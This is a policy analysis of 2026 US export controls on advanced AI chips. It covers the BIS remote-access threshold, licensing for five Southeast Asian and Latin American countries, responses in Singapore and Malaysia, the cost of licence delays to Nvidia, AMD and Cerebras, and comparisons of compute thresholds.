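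Exporters had less of a grace period. The rule included a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments already in transit, but an order still in a warehouse on 19 November came under the new requirements immediately.

### Why 12 million

BIS justifies having a threshold by saying the rule should stop companies from D:5 countries and Macau from renting enough computing power to train or run advanced AI models. The dangers it lists are weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. These are reasons to have a threshold, but they would support 5 million or 50 million about as well as 12 million.

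By a rough calculation, the figure is low for training a large model. Chips with an aggregate TPP of 12 million, running 16-bit operations at 40% of their peak speed, perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the amount at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. In three months they would perform about 2 × 10^24. That is enough to train a much smaller model or adapt an existing one, and the same chips could run a finished model for many users.

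The threshold therefore makes more sense if BIS is worried about running models as well as training them, or wants a wide margin because a Chinese company may rent from several places, than if it is estimating what a frontier developer needs. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites as key issues for industry comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

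### The licence requirement for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS described the risk of diversion there as "higher-than-normal" in its summary and "unacceptable" a few pages later. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

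This part of the rule has no size threshold. A Malaysian university that wants one server with eight advanced chips needs a licence, just as an operator that wants 10,000 does, whether or not they have Chinese customers. If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, the university could have bought the server under that rule's low-performance exception without waiting for approval.

BIS excluded companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the shipments are reported. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must report the shipments.

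The table compares an American cloud company and a Malaysian operator that each order 5,000 H100s for neighbouring sites in Johor.

| | American cloud company | Malaysian operator |
|---|---|---|
| Licence because the chips are going to Malaysia | No | Yes, from the first chip |
| Wait before the first delivery | None for a licence | Up to 90 days on paper, and possibly much longer |
| What BIS receives | Monthly reports | An application naming the parties and the end use, with a purchase order |
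| Licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Yes | Yes |

The American company can tell its customers when the chips will be running, but the Malaysian operator can't, even if all its customers are local banks and hospitals. Some customers will presumably choose the American company for that reason. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the AI Diffusion Rule would concentrate the market in a few large cloud companies, and the new exclusion could have a similar effect in these five countries.

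A Japanese or German cloud company building in Johor is in the same position as the Malaysian operator, although it could buy the same chips for a site at home without a licence. A local company that only houses servers for an American business may be better off, because Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering American end users as well as American consignees.

The exclusion is easier to defend on security grounds than on commercial ones. The US government can inspect an American company's records and prosecute its executives, which it can't easily do with a private company in Johor. But the location of a company's headquarters is an imperfect guide to the risk. An American company can also rent chips to a reseller that hides a Chinese customer. BIS's monthly reports cover shipments, so BIS can learn little from them about who logs in afterwards.

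### What BIS rescinded and renamed

The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. Exporters therefore no longer face a conflict between the published regulation and a press release with instructions to ignore it.

BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Under that rule, a chip made abroad can fall under the EAR if its manufacture depends on certain American technology. BIS relies on the rule to control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

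McGuire had complained in May that the guidance did nothing about chip factories, which he thought no longer had to make sure they weren't producing advanced chips for Chinese front companies. BIS partly addressed this in November. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and the new rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a place subject to a licence requirement.

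The November rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still wrote of American "leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)". A footnote in the November rule attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" has the same classification numbers as the AI chips in the earlier rules, so the new term does not refer to a more powerful class of product.

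### Responses in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore tried to keep its access to the chips by offering to help enforce the rule. On 17 November two ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and American officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, was in San Francisco that day. She wanted "trusted access" for genuine companies, according to Ng's *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (2026).

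Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). By the next day, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). This agreement did not lift the licence requirement.

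Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators on 18 November to comply. He said the rule would give investors "clear direction", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But he also said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule applies to data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it had official details.

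Johari added that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in breach of American rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. His comments address smuggling, but the new control mainly covers remote use, which can happen while the chips stay in Malaysia.

Both governments had a strong reason to sound cooperative, because BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

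#### The blacklisting of Megaspeed

A few days later, on 24 November, the United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer, to its trade blacklist, along with six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American and Singaporean authorities were already investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and Malaysia was looking into its local unit. Megaspeed had denied the allegations before the listing.

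Speedmatrix is one of the Malaysian companies on the list. According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. If the report is right, this resembles the arrangement that section 744.24 is meant to control, in which a local company holds the chips and a Chinese company uses them.

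Malaysia's trade ministry responded by having its investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. The Malaysian government was now passing on an American blacklist itself, which went beyond asking operators to obey American law.

#### Operators and investors

Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country approved RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investments in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of its total approved investment. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital had "become more selective" but had not fled. Tan expected funding problems for projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply.

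A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian project was gloomier, predicting that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity and set aside half of the capacity for Chinese clients. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and some of those reservations may have been speculative, since he acknowledged that locking in a low energy price could be worth more to an operator than the penalty for not using the power.

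Shares in one Malaysian company, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). But bankers had already said on 13 November that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, as Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Lenders were worried about the smuggling investigation and the controls that might follow, so the rule was not the only cause of the sector's difficulties.

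China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### The extra work for BIS

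The rule adds new kinds of application to the workload of a licensing office that was already behind, but large data centres alone should not add many. If each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects needed four licences a year, BIS would receive 468 more applications, about 1.5% of the 30,500 it processed in 2025. The real number should be lower, because some of the projects belong to American companies and others do not need AI chips.

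Small orders are harder to predict. The rule has no size threshold, so every non-American company, laboratory and university in the five countries needs a licence for even one advanced chip. Singapore and Brazil have many such buyers. BIS could have exempted orders below a few dozen chips, which would have kept most of these buyers out of the licensing queue, at little risk to security if it also limited each buyer's yearly total.

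Applications about rented computing power will probably take the most time per case. Reviewers have to trace who owns an operator's customers, decide whether its sites are linked, and judge whether a system described as a recommender really is one. Many of these cases will arrive together because every existing service has the same February deadline. The licensing officers who handle them will have less time for an order from Riyadh or for a local operator in Johor with no Chinese customers.

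The exclusion for American companies, by contrast, reduces the licensing load by keeping many of the largest orders for the five countries out of the queue. BIS will still need staff to read the monthly reports if it is to spot suspicious ones. An arrangement with Singapore could reduce the load further if it produced a list of approved buyers like the Emirati one.

BIS also has to read the public comments, which are due four weeks before the compliance deadline for existing services. That leaves BIS little time to change the 12 million threshold.

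## What licence delays cost Nvidia, AMD and data centre projects abroad

The November 2026 rule will add more orders to an already long licensing queue, but the chipmakers won't necessarily lose money because of the wait. Arguments about export controls often fail to distinguish between sales the government forbids, sales it delays, and sales lost because the buyer went elsewhere, though the sums involved are very different.

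Suppose a foreign buyer orders $1 billion of Nvidia chips. If the licence takes an extra 120 days and Nvidia's cost of capital is 10% a year, getting the money late costs it at most about $33 million. If the buyer chooses a competitor and no other customer replaces the order, Nvidia loses about $750 million of gross profit, because its gross margin is around 75%. If Nvidia has already made the chips and can't sell them to anyone, it loses the whole $1 billion.

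### The charges for the H20, MI308 and H200

The largest published losses come from sales that the US government stopped. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip the company had designed for China, needed an export licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. With those shipments, the H20 would have made up about 15% of the quarter's revenue.

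Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for purchases it had committed to. Adding this to the $2.5 billion of missing sales would count some of the loss twice, because part of the charge is the cost of making those same chips.

AMD's equivalent chip was the MI308. Taipei Times (2025) reported that AMD had expected the restrictions to cost it $1.5 billion of revenue that year. Its $800 million charge in the second quarter was much smaller than Nvidia's but was equivalent to a similar share of quarterly revenue. Based on the comparison in AMD's results a year later, AMD would have made an operating profit of about $670 million without the charge, instead of a loss of $134 million.

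| Chip | Charge | Share of revenue in the period | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $4.5 billion, quarter to April 2025 | 10% | US licences from August 2025, but China restricted sales |
| AMD MI308 | $800 million, second quarter of 2025 | 10% | AMD reversed about $360 million after sales resumed |
| Nvidia H200 | $0.4 billion, half-year to July 2026 | 0.2% | Small shipments to China |

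AMD's sales of the MI308 to China were at first forbidden, then partly delayed. In November 2025 AMD was still waiting for the Commerce Department to review licence applications, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). TrendForce reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said some licences had arrived and the company was holding part-finished stock in case the market opened. In the fourth quarter AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China. The reversal left it with a net charge of about $440 million for 2025.

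Nvidia fared worse because Beijing blocked the H20 and most of the H200s after Washington had licensed them. Slow American licensing therefore can't explain the whole H200 charge, although the American terms were also expensive. Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter to July that it had been unable to pass any of the 25% import tariff on to its Chinese customers.

### How much revenue depends on licences

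China has become a small part of Nvidia's business. Licensed Hopper sales of $2.4 billion made up about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026. For the following quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, and assumed no revenue from data centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That quarter has an extra week, but Nvidia still expected to grow without data centre sales in China.

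The 2% understates what Nvidia might have sold. If China had kept the 15% share that the H20 would have had in early 2025, that share would now be worth about $20 billion a quarter. All of that would have been extra revenue only if Nvidia had chips to spare and Beijing let them in.

The amount at stake in the Middle East is harder to find. Nvidia sorts its revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters, and those outside the United States accounted for 38% in the quarter to July. This figure includes sales to Taiwanese server makers whose machines may end up in Texas, and leaves out chips that an American cloud company buys for Abu Dhabi. Billing addresses don't reliably show where chips are used either. Fortune (2025) reported that customers invoiced in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, but Nvidia said the products almost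 always went elsewhere. American customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data centre sales billed in Singapore.

Assuming each GB300 sells for $50,000, the 70,000 chips approved for G42 and Humain in November 2025 would bring Nvidia roughly $3.5 billion, or about 3% of its revenue in a single recent quarter. At the same price, the 500,000 chips a year reported for the Emirates would bring in roughly $25 billion, about 5% of annual revenue at the current rate. A year's delay to the whole programme would be visible in Nvidia's accounts, but a few months' delay to G42's first order would be hard to spot.

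Nvidia warned that licensing for the region "may not be resolved before significant business opportunities evaporate", and that even a granted licence may be temporary or carry financial requirements that a customer can't or won't meet. It also complained that existing conditions limit foreign companies' ability to build large clusters and rent them out. It put no dollar figure on these warnings. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so they are better evidence of Nvidia's concerns than of its losses.

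### When another buyer takes the chips

If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, an unanswered licence application from Riyadh may cost it nothing. Nvidia earns about the same by selling the chips to the next customer, who benefits from getting them sooner. The Saudi buyer moves back in the queue and loses money because of the delay.

Supply has been tight enough to make this plausible. According to TrendForce, Nvidia said in November 2025 that cloud capacity was sold out and that its chips, including the Ampere generation from 2020, were fully in use. In August 2026 it warned of shortages of memory components (Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026)).

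Nvidia made a similar argument when the licence requirement reached the Middle East in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the company expected sales to China and the other affected destinations to fall sharply the next quarter, but thought strong growth elsewhere would more than make up for this. Its revenue has since grown to $215.9 billion in the year to January 2026, as one would expect if other customers were buying the chips. Nvidia may still have lost some sales, since it might have reserved more factory capacity in 2023 if it had been sure of selling to everyone.

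A chip made for one market is hard to sell elsewhere. American customers had little reason to buy an H20 when they could get a much faster chip, so the stock was worth little once it couldn't be sold in China. Before production starts, a company may be able to use the factory capacity for another product, but it can't turn a finished H20 into an H100. AMD's part-finished MI308s were probably harder to repurpose than unused factory capacity but easier than finished chips.

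A chip sold worldwide can also become hard to sell if it is held too long. Nvidia sold the H200 around the world, yet took a charge on H200 stock in 2026, by which time the newer Blackwell generation made up most of its revenue. A data centre that still uses its older chips may not want to buy more of the same generation.

The shortage may also end. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. If demand weakened, delays would cost Nvidia much more than they do now, because it would still owe its suppliers and a delayed Gulf order would leave it with chips that no one else was waiting for.

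A small server maker with a single Gulf contract would probably find resale harder than Nvidia does, because it may have built the machines to that customer's design and has fewer buyers waiting.

### Cerebras and its Emirati customers

Cerebras, a Californian company that makes computers around a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, depends on far fewer customers. Two Emirati customers, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), provided about 86% of its $510 million revenue in 2025, or roughly $110 million a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. If every sale to them had slipped by three months, Cerebras would have lost most of a quarter's revenue, while a delayed order of that size would have barely affected Nvidia's revenue.

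The share of revenue from Gulf customers is an upper limit on the share that depends on export licences, because these customers can also install their machines in the United States or rent computing power there, and neither needs a licence.

G42's share of revenue fell from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, so most of the 86% must have come from the university. The split matters for licensing because BIS's July 2026 list of approved Emirati buyers includes G42 but not MBZUAI. It is unclear whether the university counts as a government agency, which would also exempt it from the licence requirement.

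Cerebras is becoming less exposed to licence delays. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business as significant customers alongside the two Emirati ones. Hardware fell from 70% of Cerebras' revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 57% a year later, as cloud and other services grew faster. Cerebras (2026) reported that its cloud business nearly quadrupled in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. It also had $1.7 billion in cash at the end of March, so a late licence would now be much easier to survive.

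### What a wait costs the buyer

A buyer can't resell its place in the queue, and it may be paying for an empty data centre while it waits. If a finished data centre is worth $500 million, excluding the chips, and its owner has a 10% cost of capital, each day it stands empty costs $500 million × 10% ÷ 365, or about $137,000. A 120-day wait costs about $16 million.

The chips also lose value during a delay because newer models keep coming out. If the owner has committed to pay a fixed $1 billion for chips that will be worth running until five years after the original delivery date, a 120-day delay uses up 6.6% of that time. That is about $66 million of the purchase price if the value falls evenly.

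The table shows the same hypothetical data centre under three licence waits: BIS's 62-day average for 2025, the 120 days above, and the 180 days that more than half of the companies in the CSIS survey exceeded.

| Cost to the buyer | 62 days | 120 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty $500 million building | $8 million | $16 million | $25 million |
| Ageing of $1 billion of chips, five-year life | $34 million | $66 million | $99 million |
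| Ageing of $1 billion of chips, eight-year life | $21 million | $41 million | $62 million |

Ageing costs more than the empty building in every case, but its estimate is less certain. A five-year life may be too short for the chips, given Nvidia's remark that its 2020 chips were still fully in use, although Nvidia has an interest in saying so. Chips may also lose value faster at first, which would make an early delay more expensive. A buyer that can switch to a newer model at the same price may lose nothing through ageing. But a licence covers only the items in the application, so switching could mean applying again.

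These figures already account for much of the rent the owner would have earned, so adding lost rent would count the same loss twice. They exclude penalties owed to customers and the cost of idle staff.

A licence delay costs a data centre owner money only if the site is otherwise ready before the chips arrive. Suppose the building takes 12 months, the licence six, and delivery another four. An owner that applies on the first day of construction has its chips two months early and loses nothing to licensing. If it applies six months later, the building stands empty for four months. G42's six-month wait for a Stargate UAE licence fell during construction, so it may have cost little.

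Applying early is hard because the application needs a purchase order. A developer may not be able to sign one until its lenders are satisfied, and the lenders may want to see the licence first. The order can be conditional on the licence, but the supplier then has to agree to hold a delivery slot that might never be used.

Outside the Gulf, the refusal of H200s for Alibaba's Malaysian data centres counts as a forbidden sale rather than a delayed one. By early December, other Malaysian operators had waited at most about two weeks under the November rule, too short a time to measure the rule's cost.

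### Power, memory and packaging

Many data centres would be late even if BIS answered every licence application the same day. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 lists grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Packaging joins a processor to its memory, so a shortage of it limits the supply of finished AI chips even when factories can make enough processors.

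The agency found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and it expects that some will never be built. AI chips can normally go to all four places without an export licence, so licensing can't be the main reason for those delays, and faster decisions by BIS would not fix them.

Licensing probably matters more where a government can provide land, money and power quickly, as in Abu Dhabi, because the chips are more likely to arrive last. Even so, a buyer who got a licence faster would still have to wait if Nvidia had no chips available, and the two waits may overlap. A project that starts a six-month wait for a licence and an eight-month wait for a transformer at the same time is delayed by eight months, not 14.

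It is hard to blame a particular delay on licensing without knowing when the exporter applied, when BIS approved the licence, and when the site was ready for the chips. Companies usually publish only the last of these dates, if any.

### Whether buyers turned to Chinese chips

Buyers in China turned to domestic chips mostly because Beijing told them to, though licensing contributed by making American supply unreliable. Nvidia argues that its exclusion from China has helped competitors there attract developers and customers, a base they can use to challenge it elsewhere. That would hurt Nvidia for longer than the H20 charge, but it would not appear in the company's accounts until those competitors started winning orders abroad.

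There is little evidence about the rest of the world. Nvidia wrote that licensing encourages customers in the Middle East and other regions to look for alternatives, including suppliers in China, Europe and Israel. It also wrote that export controls have already led foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from competitors. It named no government, customer or order for either claim.

The US-China Business Council's survey doesn't show what licence delays cost either, because it did not separate out AI chips. Huawei's data centre in Egypt is not evidence that a customer gave up waiting for an American licence.

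No public case appears to show a large buyer outside China abandoning a pending American order and installing Chinese AI chips instead. G42, the best-documented buyer, gave up Huawei technology and then waited for its American chips. Its choice may not be typical, because it had investment from Microsoft and its own government negotiating on its behalf. A smaller operator with an empty building and no influence in Washington has more reason to buy whatever chips are available, and its decision would be less likely to make the news.

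## How the thresholds compare and why there is no single definition

A data centre developer could avoid much of the cost of waiting if it knew, before signing a purchase order, whether the order was large enough to get a long review. In 2024 officials had not published a figure for what counted as large. Since then they have published, drafted or discussed more than a dozen, in several different units.

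The table lists the limits roughly in order of size, converted into H100s at about 15,800 TPP each and GB300s at 60,000. The GB300 figure comes from Nvidia's data sheet for a rack of 72 chips, which implies 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second per chip, multiplied by four bits. When a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the EAR use the highest value.

| Limit | Case and status | What officials count | Effect of exceeding it | H100s | GB300s |
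|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | November 2026 rule, in force | Chips for non-American buyers in five countries | Exporter needs a licence | 1 | 1 |
| 3.2 million TPP | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | One shipment under the low-performance exception | Exporter notifies BIS | 200 | 53 |
| 12 million TPP | November 2026 rule, in force | Computing power that a data centre or linked group provides to companies from D:5 countries or Macau | Exporter or operator needs a licence | 760 | 200 |
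| 26.9 million TPP | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | One buyer's purchases in a calendar year under that exception | Buyer needs a licence or validated status for more | 1,700 | 450 |
| 1,000 GB300s | March 2026 draft, withdrawn | One buyer's installation | Buyer needs approval before the licence application | 3,800 | 1,000 |
| 253 million TPP | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Running total for a buyer in the favoured group | Exporter sends BIS the buyer's certificate | 16,000 | 4,200 |
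| 633 million TPP, rising to 5.06 billion | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | One validated company's stock in one country | Company can install no more | 40,000 to 320,000 | 10,600 to 84,400 |
| 790 million TPP | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Chips licensed for one country, 2025 to 2027 | BIS refuses further licences | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| 75,000 H200s | China licences, reported but never published | One Chinese customer's purchases | Not reported | 75,000 | 19,800 |
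| 35,000 GB300s | Gulf licences, approved November 2025 | Purchases by G42 and Humain, each with its own limit | Humain needs another licence; G42 has been exempt since July 2026 | 133,000 | 35,000 |
| 200,000 GB300s | March 2026 draft, withdrawn | One operator's installation in one country | Investment, government assurances or both | 758,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 million H200s | China licences, reported but never published | All sales to China | Not reported | 1 million | 264,000 |
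| 500,000 chips a year | Gulf licences, reported but never published | Nvidia's most advanced chips for the Emirates | Not reported | 1.9 million | 500,000 |
| 25% and 7% of a company's computing power | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Share outside the United States and favoured group, and in any one country there | Company can place no more | Varies | Varies |
| 50% of shipments for US use | January 2026 rule on China, in force | A seller's exports of one model to China and Macau | Presumption of denial applies | Varies | Varies |

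These limits are only roughly comparable because they apply to different quantities: a yearly total, a stock and an amount rented out. A company that bought 20 million TPP a year from 2025 to 2027 would have stayed within the yearly limit of 26.9 million while accumulating 60 million.

Even a limit stated in chips can be ambiguous. The table counts each graphics processor as one chip, but Nvidia's data sheet for the earlier GB200 uses "GB200" to mean a module with two graphics processors. If officials used "GB300" the same way, the limits stated in GB300s would allow twice as many processors as the table shows.

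### Why officials used different units

The thresholds differ because BIS was trying to prevent different things. It based the ceilings for validated companies on the size of training clusters, and set the 50% limit on sales to China to protect supply for American customers. The 12 million threshold concerns rented computing power, so it would make little sense to apply it to a shipment.

What counts as a large quantity also depends on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the AI Diffusion Rule that military and intelligence services in countries of concern could benefit from "even small quantities" of advanced chips. A hundred chips might therefore be too many for a Chinese military laboratory but ordinary for a bank in Warsaw.

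Outside experts haven't agreed on a number either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which give thresholds. One would require licensing or monitoring of computing clusters of 16 or more H100s. Two others set the threshold at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second. BIS's 12 million TPP falls between those two, at 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second if the chips run at 16 bits. The four proposals would also ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. These are treaty proposals, so BIS could not simply have adopted one, and they don't share a technical standard that it could have used instead.

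### What happens when chips get faster

As each new generation of chips gets faster, a fixed TPP limit allows fewer chips, while a fixed limit on the number of chips allows more computing power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chip grew by 68.7% a year between 2007 and 2025, doubling about every 16 months.

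If TPP kept growing at that rate for three years, 12 million TPP would equal about 42 of the best new chips, down from 200 GB300s. A limit of 200,000 chips would allow nearly five times as much computing power as before. Recent progress has been a little slower. The GB300 has 3.8 times the TPP of the H100, which came out about three years earlier. The long-run trend also includes a large jump in 2017, when Nvidia added specialised circuits for AI calculations.

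A chip's TPP can also rise without the chip becoming much better for training. A GB200 has a TPP of 40,000, so the 12 million threshold allows 300 of them but only 200 GB300s. Yet Nvidia's data sheets list the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds for racks of either chip. The difference in TPP comes from faster 4-bit operations, which Nvidia promotes mainly for running finished models. A customer that trains at 8 or 16 bits would therefore get a third less useful computing power from GB300s within the same limit.

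BIS could raise a TPP limit on a schedule, as it planned to do for validated companies. Those companies' ceiling would have grown eightfold in two years, much faster than individual chips were improving. The 50% ceiling on sales to China rises automatically with American sales, but a buyer can't look up how much of it is left.

The growth of the largest training clusters is a reason to raise a TPP limit over time. BIS wrote that leading developers were increasing the computing power used for their largest models severalfold each year. Better training methods are a reason against raising the limit, because they let a developer do more with the same computing power.

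### Splitting an order

Suppose a company wants to buy 3,000 H100s, which total 47.5 million TPP, and needs a licence for anything over 26.9 million TPP. Two orders of 1,500 would each be under the limit if officials looked at them separately. The company could also divide the purchase in less obvious ways.

| How the company could split the order | What BIS could count instead | Where BIS has used or drafted this |
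|---|---|---|
| Several deliveries | The buyer's total for a year, or its whole stock | AI Diffusion Rule |
| Several suppliers | Deliveries from all suppliers | AI Diffusion Rule |
| Several subsidiaries | Everything owned by the same parent | AI Diffusion Rule |
| Several sites | All linked sites, or all of an operator's sites in a country | November 2026 rule; March 2026 draft |
| Several countries | The company's total outside a group of trusted countries | AI Diffusion Rule |
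| Several chip models | Aggregate TPP across all models | AI Diffusion Rule and November 2026 rule |

A yearly total is easier to check than a stock because officials don't need to know which chips the buyer has scrapped or sold. However, the count starts again each January. A limit on stock avoids this problem but requires regular reports from the owner.

Suppliers have a hard time counting a buyer's total across suppliers because they can't see one another's sales. For the low-performance exception, BIS relied on the buyer's certificate and also told the buyer to notify it when that total reached 26.9 million TPP. It required exporters to sell directly to the buyer instead of through distributors, which would have made it easier to trace who ended up with the chips.

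In the same rule, BIS handled staged deliveries of the less powerful chips covered by its notification exception more simply. Exporters had to state the total TPP of the completed cluster and the approvals the buyer had received in the previous 12 months. A reviewer could then judge the first delivery by the size of the finished project, provided the exporter knew the buyer's plans and reported them accurately.

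A customer renting chips can also spread its demand among several tenants. The November 2026 rule may not prevent this, because it does not make clear whether BIS counts unrelated Chinese customers together.

None of these methods works if officials don't know who the real buyer is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls rely on an ability to check how buyers use chips, detect diversion and stop buyers from pooling weaker chips, but do not provide that ability. For example, BIS could have correctly added up all the orders from New Matrix, the intermediary with the empty Beijing office, and still not known where the servers would go.

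Broader counting can also group buyers that have little to do with each other. The Emirati state owns many of the country's large companies, so counting by ultimate parent could put a bank, an airline and a data centre operator under one limit.

### Training and running models with 12 million TPP

The 12 million threshold is very low for training, since chips at that level would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. Dividing TPP by the bit length gives operations per second, in trillions. At 16 bits and 40% of peak speed, the calculation is:

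- 12 million ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second at peak
- 7.5 × 10^17 × 40% = 3 × 10^17 operations per second in practice
- 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or 10.6 years

Training entirely at 8 bits could cut the time for those roughly 760 H100s to a little over five years. Two hundred GB300s have the same aggregate TPP but would need about 16 years at 16 bits, because more of their TPP comes from 4-bit operations.

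A developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold, to finish in 90 days. On the same assumptions, a cluster with 26.9 million TPP would take 4.7 years, and one with 253 million TPP would take about six months. A country that put its whole allocation of 790 million TPP into one cluster could finish in two months.

In January 2025, BIS used 10^26 training operations as its measure of an advanced model. If it wanted only to stop a single data centre from training a model of that size for a Chinese company, it could have set the threshold 20 times higher and the training would still have taken about six months. A lower threshold is easier to defend as a margin for error, because a developer with better methods could match such a model using fewer operations.

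The same computing power can do much more when running a finished model. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per active parameter (the learned numbers it uses at each step) to process a token (a fragment of text). Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and the chips run it at 8 bits and 10% of their peak speed. Then 12 million TPP could process about 750,000 tokens a second, or 65 billion a day, enough to give 6.5 million people 10,000 tokens each daily. Actual speeds vary a lot, but a service that size could aid cyber-espionage or disinformation, two of the dangers BIS listed.

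Counting linked sites together does little to limit this use, because a company can run separate copies of a finished model at unconnected sites. To limit it, BIS would have to count everything a customer rents worldwide, which would require operators to share information about their customers with BIS or one another.

Linked sites complicate the comparison for training too. Forty-three data centres, each just under the threshold, would together have enough computing power to perform 10^26 operations in about 90 days. They would probably count as linked if they worked as a unified whole. It is less clear how BIS would treat sites that train separately for days and only occasionally combine their results.

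### The case for leaving "large" undefined

No official appears to have published a full argument for leaving "large" undefined, but several have acted as though they preferred it that way. In 2024 the Commerce Department put the limits for approved data centres in private letters, and the second Trump administration later negotiated chip volumes for each Gulf buyer separately.

The best reason for discretion is that risk depends more on the buyer and the site than on the number of chips. The China licences support this, since an order from a suspected front company may deserve more scrutiny than a much larger one from Alibaba, whose data centres are easier to find and inspect. But according to the House committee, the officials who had that discretion rated the diversion risk as "low" in every Nvidia and AMD application, so they did not distinguish much between applications.

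A published limit would also tempt buyers to order just below it. BIS never enforced the limits in the AI Diffusion Rule, so there is little direct evidence of how buyers would size their orders. But companies have designed chips to stay within published limits, as Nvidia did for Chinese customers after the 2022 controls, and cutting an order from 1,000 chips to 999 would be easier. Counting orders over a full year and across all of a parent company's subsidiaries would reduce the benefit of ordering below the limit, but not remove it.

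Finally, a published number can become outdated faster than BIS can change it. The GB200 and GB300 show how quickly this can happen. But officials must also update an unpublished cut-off, and nobody outside the government can tell if it is out of date.

### The case for publishing a limit

BIS argued for published limits in January 2025 on the grounds of predictability. It cited the Export Control Reform Act, which calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" but also have "the flexibility to be adapted". The law can therefore be cited for or against published limits, although the unexplained 2024 slowdown is hard to reconcile with its call for transparency.

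Published limits would have let the Polish company plan its orders, which a Saudi company could not do in 2024. But such limits do little to help companies plan if the government soon abandons them, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

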